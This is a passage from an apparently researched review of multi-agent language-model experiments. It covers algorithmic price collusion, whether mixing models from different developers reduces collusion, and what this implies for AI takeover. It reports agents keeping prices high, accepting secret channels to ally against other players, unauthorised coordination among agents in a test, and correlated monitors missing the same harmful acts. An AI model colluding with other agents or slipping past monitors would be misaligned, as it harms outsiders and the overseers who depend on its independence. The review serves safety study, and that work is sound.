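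Across the six pairs, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 Nano. Lee reports the same order in the market with all four models, but the figures for that market put Claude slightly ahead of DeepSeek, at 0.16 and 0.12. The pattern resembles price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and the others sell just below it and take more of the customers.

The gap lasted because the leader rarely responded. After round 30, Gemini cut its own price in the round following a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. In the theory of tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high because they expect punishment if they cut them, but these two models seem to keep prices high more by default. A bolder rival could perhaps cut by fifty cents instead of six and keep most of the gain, though nobody has tested this. Huynh and colleagues' warning about self-play applies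 here too, since four copies that never undercut one another look like a stable cartel even if none of them would respond to a price cut.

GPT-5 Nano also made prices less stable. Only 11 of the 100 runs that included it reached a stable price, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without it. Markets with only Gemini sellers settled in 19 of 20 runs, but two GPT-5 Nano sellers were enough to destabilize Gemini's prices. Lee tested one prompt and only cheap models with little reasoning, so the ranking of the four models may not hold for larger versions or other instructions.

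### Is diversity a safeguard?

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, the January 2026 review, recommends mixing models from different developers, partly because of evidence that more agents and more algorithmic diversity reduce collusion. It cites *AI Pricing, Agent Heterogeneity, and Collusion*, a 2025 paper by Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and Yuan that appears to be an earlier version of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. The 2025 paper's summary reports both findings, but it also says that differences in model size alone don't reduce collusion, which the review omits. In the later version, the algorithmic diversity consists of a language model facing a Q-learning program. No experiment in that version pairs language models from different developers, so it can't support the review's recommendation.

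The paper's other finding is that more sellers reduce collusion, but every added seller was another copy of the same model, so this isn't evidence about diversity. The finding is also weaker than it looks, because the paper measures every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The table recalculates the results with the demand formula.

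| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Rise reported | Rise above own competitive price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% | 0.36 |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a market of three. Collusion weakened with four sellers and again with five, but five sellers still charged about 15% more than the competitive price. The figures for five are rough because those markets never settled and the price is the average of the lowest prices in the last round. Adding three copies of one model lowered the index from 0.91 to 0.36. Changing only the model made about as much difference in Lee's four-seller markets, from 0.79 for Claude to 0.24 for DeepSeek.

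Evidence from a different kind of market agrees with Lee's result for profits. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents choose how much of several products to sell, with prices set by total supply. Agents in such markets can collude by dividing the products between them, so that each faces little competition in its own. Three of the pairs ran on a single model and three combined models from different developers. According to Lee, the two kinds of pair colluded to a broadly similar degree. A system of public rules with automatic penalties cut the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%, but a written ban in the prompt had no reliable effect. With GPT-5-mini in the two-seller pricing game, by contrast, an instruction to avoid collusion lowered patient sellers' prices from 2.31 to 1.04, close to cost, so the effect of a ban seems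 to depend on the model or the market.

Sellers can also differ in how their owners connect a model to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market with identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that set a price every round from the raw record, including their rivals' prices, could keep prices high when they competed with each other. Agents that read a summary of past results and chose probabilities over prices for the next 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price.

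Bichler and colleagues also put an agent of the first kind against one that chose probabilities anew every round and couldn't see its rival's price. The first could set a high price, which the second learned to undercut. The first then occasionally cut its own price briefly to win customers before raising it again. Both prices could stay above cost, so differences between sellers don't guarantee buyers the competitive price.

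Mixing models has some theoretical support. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) models firms that use algorithms to set a price for each customer, and finds that buyers are worse off when the firms' algorithms make more similar predictions. Under this model, changing developers would help only if the new algorithm predicted differently, which is less certain because models from different developers make correlated errors. Field evidence is also indirect. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that a rival without such software can hold prices down, but it doesn't show whether a rival with another vendor's software would.

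Prices fall most consistently when the sellers differ in a way that leaves one less able or less willing to keep prices up. Prices were lower with a myopic seller, a seller that couldn't see its rival's prices, or a Q-learning program than with two patient, well-informed copies of one language model. Only one of these cases had a proper baseline, and there the drop was no larger than expected from the weaker seller's habits. Using another developer's model, or a smaller model from the same family, is a much less reliable sign of such a seller.

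The effect on buyers also depends on which market the new model enters. The average price was 2.29 in all-Gemini markets, 1.51 in all-DeepSeek markets, and 1.82 in markets with two sellers of each. Replacing two Gemini sellers with DeepSeek therefore lowers the price by 0.47, while replacing two DeepSeek sellers with Gemini raises it by 0.31. A rule requiring sellers to use more than one developer's model would help buyers in the all-Gemini market and harm them in the all-DeepSeek market.

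## What the games can show about takeover and conflict

The collusion-versus-conflict tradeoff applies beyond prices to the possibility that AIs will one day act together to take power from people, which writers on AI risk call takeover. The tradeoff holds only if replacing copies of one model with models from several developers makes harmful joint action less likely but also makes useful cooperation less likely or conflict more likely. If the replacement had only one of these effects, it would bring either protection from harmful joint action or the drawbacks, but not both.

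### Why evidence on one half doesn't settle the other

Mixing models can break up useful cooperation without breaking up collusion, because the two may need different numbers of agents. Suppose six agents, three from each of two developers, work well only with agents from the same developer. A project that needs all six will fail, but three agents from one developer can still plot together. If instead the plot needs all six to keep quiet and the project needs only three, mixing prevents the plot and leaves the project possible.

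Even a perfect measure of cooperation would leave out the effects on people outside the group. Suppose each of four agents can pay 10 tokens into a joint project, and every payment returns 5 tokens to each of the four. Each payment then leaves the payer 5 tokens worse off and the group as a whole 10 tokens better off. In one version of the game, each payment also cleans part of a river, which is worth 6 tokens to a town downstream. In another version, with the same payoffs for the agents, each payment supports a joint price rise that costs customers 15 tokens.

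| | Agents' gain | Outsiders' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| River, 3 of 4 agents pay | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| River, 1 of 4 pays | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Price rise, 3 of 4 pay | 30 | −45 | −15 |
| Price rise, 1 of 4 pays | 10 | −15 | −5 |

The agents' own payoffs are the same in both versions, so agents that consider only their own payoffs will make the same moves in each. If mixing cuts the number of payers from three to one, everyone together loses 32 tokens in the river version and gains 10 in the price version. A study that reports only the share of agents paying can't distinguish these outcomes.

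Vallinder and Hughes leave open the question of how to build agents that make this distinction, cooperating but refusing to collude. In the example, such agents would pay for the river and refuse to join the price rise. Mixing models doesn't produce that behaviour by itself, because a mix that makes joint action harder may do so in both versions. Tewolde and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results, that cooperation among agents that disregard everyone else can lower overall welfare.

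### Studies that come close to measuring both

No published experiment seems to measure both useful cooperation and harmful joint action in single-model and mixed groups of the same models, though two studies from 2026 do part of this.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a secret advantage over the other players, either a private message channel with one partner or a set of private hints for the pair. The baseline offer described the advantage as secret and unfair to the others. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the alliance formed only if the partner also agreed.

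Four small open models from Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba then played two games. One was Cleanup, a river-cleaning game like Guo and colleagues', in which agents can freeze a neighbour for five steps. Once an alliance had a private channel, the players outside it almost stopped cleaning and their scores levelled off, while the allies kept earning. The researchers' equality score is 1 when all four players earn the same and 0.5 when two of them split everything. It fell from 0.937 to 0.670 with a private channel, and was 0.786 with hints instead. The alliances paired Mistral-7B with a model from Meta or Alibaba, so having different developers did not prevent the models from allying.

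This study recorded both harmful joint action and useful cooperation (cleaning) in a mixed group. But its main results include no single-model groups, so they don't show whether mixing made alliances rarer.

The offers allow a rough comparison, because one group of four contained GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude refused every offer and invitation. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time but invited Claude in 97% of cases, so 3% of its offers led to an alliance. DeepSeek-R1 also mostly invited Claude, and 5% of its offers led to an alliance. Gemini mostly invited GPT-4.1, and 97% of its offers led to an alliance. Averaged over the four models, 26% of hint offers and 38% of channel offers produced an alliance. The main results don't show whether the three willing models would also accept invitations from their own copies. If they would, the matched baseline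 for single-model groups is about 75%.

So one model that refuses can block many alliances, but only if other agents invite it. Another group of four larger open models also had one model that refused, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The other three invited each other, and all of their alliances formed.

Claude's refusal also depended on the wording. When a neutral description didn't mention unfairness, it accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Four newer frontier models also accepted under the neutral wording. Someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to call the tool unfair, so a mixed group can't rely on a member like Claude to refuse.

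*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied teams that share a goal, such as assigning software tasks or moving patients between hospital departments. The study gave two agents a private channel and measured how far the team fell short of the best possible plan and how much better the pair did than everyone else.

Without any instruction to collude, pairs with a private channel gained an advantage over the rest of their team in 11 of 19 models, compared with teams that had no private channel. This is weak evidence, because if the channel had no effect, at least 11 models would show an advantage by chance about one time in three. When the prompt told the pair to maximise its own reward, pairs gained an advantage in 15 models, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about one time in a hundred.

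In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually gained an advantage while the team's total stayed close to normal. A researcher who looked only at the team's total would have missed this collusion.

Some colluders did worse after trying to persuade their teammates, because both colluders picked the task that was best for them and got in each other's way. Being alike can therefore hinder a coalition whose members need to do different things. Most of the teams ran on a single model, and Nakamura and colleagues leave mixed teams to future work.

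### From small games to the scenario

The games also differ from the takeover scenario in ways that could bias what they show.

Most of the games have no outsiders to harm. In pricing games a formula stands in for the buyers, and in the fishery nobody buys the fish. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Agents trained not to hurt people might back out once the prompt describes the victims, in which case the games overstate harmful joint action. But ten of the twelve models Zeng and Rudzicz tested almost always accepted a tool that the offer described as unfair to the other players. Those players were AI agents, and models may treat human victims differently.

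Few games let agents attack each other, so "conflict" usually means catching too many fish or not contributing a share. This probably understates how much harm conflict can do. In GovSim, the worst outcome is an empty lake, and every agent keeps what it has caught. In a real conflict, agents could also destroy what others have, including bystanders' property. It is unknown whether an option to attack would make mixed groups fight more often, since fear of retaliation can also restrain agents. In the donor game, the option to destroy a recipient's units hurt Gemini groups but not Claude groups. The simulated town allowed violence, but it had only one published run per group.

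Researchers also usually prompt every agent to earn as much as it can for itself, or give it no goal at all. Writers on takeover fear that training will give all copies of a model the same unintended goal, and so a reason to work together. Copies prompted to compete have less reason to do so, so the games probably understate how readily a single-model population could combine. Agents in a mixed group also get the same instructions, so they clash less than AIs trained into incompatible goals would. The games therefore probably understate both how much mixing models reduces the risk of takeover and how much it raises the risk of conflict.

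Most experiments have between two and twelve agents, which probably makes useful cooperation look easier than it would be in larger groups. Larger groups drifted towards selfish play in all three games that Willis and colleagues tested. In groups of four, selection between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games. It is unknown whether larger groups make harmful joint action easier or harder. Large conspiracies have free riders too, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many agents from a single developer had coordinated without authorisation during a test that July.

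It is harder to say in which direction the strong effect of wording biases the results. Tests that label an act as unfair probably understate how often agents would join in, because real offers won't carry the label. It is unknown whether tests overstate or understate the effect of mixing models. Experimenters usually give all agents nearly the same prompt, whereas agents working for different firms would have different instructions even if they ran on one model. Both single-model and mixed populations may therefore be more varied in the real world than in the laboratory. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Nakamura and colleagues tried to make recognition less likely but did not measure it.

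### How independent are models from different developers?

The protective half of the tradeoff depends on models from different developers being different enough to hinder a joint plan. Two studies from September 2026 suggest that these models are less independent of each other than their separate development would lead one to expect.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each of the 703 possible pairs, they took the cases in which at least one model was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then corrected for chance:

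κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same error rates would agree, given how often the other models chose each wrong answer. Independent models would score about 0, and the score can't exceed 1.

They also measured how much the models differed by comparing their answers to a separate set of open-ended prompts. If a compression program can shrink two models' answers much further together than apart, the answers share patterns. After an adjustment for the characters each model uses, this measure predicted shared failures. The average κ fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different fifth of pairs. Differences in what the answers meant had almost no power to predict shared failures, with average κ of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two ends.

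Choosing models that differ more might therefore cut shared mistakes by about half, but even the most different pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. The number of developers is a poor measure of how much the models differ. The result is a fairly weak correlation (−0.216 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning), although it had the same sign on all ten benchmarks. The models answered questions alone, without tools or partners, so the study doesn't show how they would behave as agents.

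In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven models make trading decisions in 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared what was left across the 21 pairs of models. These remainders moved together more closely when the two models were more capable. Having the same developer made no significant difference.

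This limits how much a group gains from adding models. If each model's remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between two models is ρ, the variance of the average of *N* models is:

(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second doesn't. Ross and colleagues estimate one model's variance at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. With these values, the average of even a very large group is about as noisy as the average of two independent models.

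The evidence on developers is less solid than this arithmetic. The 21 pairs come from only seven models and aren't independent, because each model appears in six of them, so the statistical tests probably overstate how certain the result is. Tieman and Markou handled the same problem by resampling whole models. What Ross and colleagues call correlated behaviour also includes sensible reactions to price trends and analysts' views that all the models saw, and more capable models may simply react to these more consistently.

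The same study simulated a market in which language models traded alongside random traders. With accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as the models' share grew. But when every agent read the same false commentary claiming that the asset's stated value was 25–30% too high, the pricing error was five to seven times as large in an all-model market as in a market of random traders. Each market used only one kind of model. Ross and colleagues argue that having more providers would not remove the main cause of such failures, since every model reads the same news, but they did not test this in a market that combined different models.

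These findings weaken the case that mixing models is protective, for two reasons. Models that react alike to the same signal can act together without a plan, so replacing some of them with another developer's models may change little. Similar models may also be poor at checking each other. Suppose a monitoring model misses 10% of harmful acts. Adding a second monitor with the same miss rate would cut the share that both miss to 1% if their misses were independent, but only to 5.5% if the correlation between their misses were 0.5. If more capable models are also more alike, the protection from mixing could weaken as models improve.

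The question of conflict doesn't narrow in the same way. Two models may both wrongly believe that a lake can support catches of 20 tons each, and empty it together. A model that fails the same exam questions as another may still refuse its invitation to collude, as Claude did under the original wording.

### What a small game can still show

Despite these gaps, the games can refute general claims, since one counterexample is enough. Vallinder and Hughes take their own study to disprove the claim that language models can always evolve human-like cooperation. Mixing doesn't always weaken cooperation either, since groups that combined Qwen and Grok agents reached their target far more often than their matched baseline. The alliances in Zeng and Rudzicz's games show that models trained by different developers can combine against others. The games are much weaker evidence for general claims. If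 ten mixes failed to collude, that would tell us little about whether an eleventh would, and less about whether far more capable models would.

Games can also reveal mechanisms, some of which don't depend on the details of a model. If a group has no margin, one missed payment ruins it, whichever member misses it. A model that refuses to collude blocks an alliance only if it is invited to join. Anyone planning to rely on a mix of models can check whether these conditions hold in their own system.

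A group's cooperation rate is not enough to identify the mechanism behind it. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of their Llama 4 agents with agents that chose at random, the group's cooperation over time followed the human pattern more closely on the fixed networks, but the agents' decision rules still didn't match people's. To find the mechanism, experimenters have to change one thing at a time, for example by replacing the model that refuses and leaving the other agents unchanged.

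A direct test of the tradeoff would put the same four models into single-model groups and a mixed group, and give every group a joint project and the option of a private channel. Prompts would describe the project as benefiting outsiders in half of the games and harming them in the other half. If the tradeoff holds, the mixed group will contribute less than its matched baseline in both halves and form fewer alliances. If the mixed group contributes less only when outsiders gain, diversity has reduced useful cooperation without protecting anyone.
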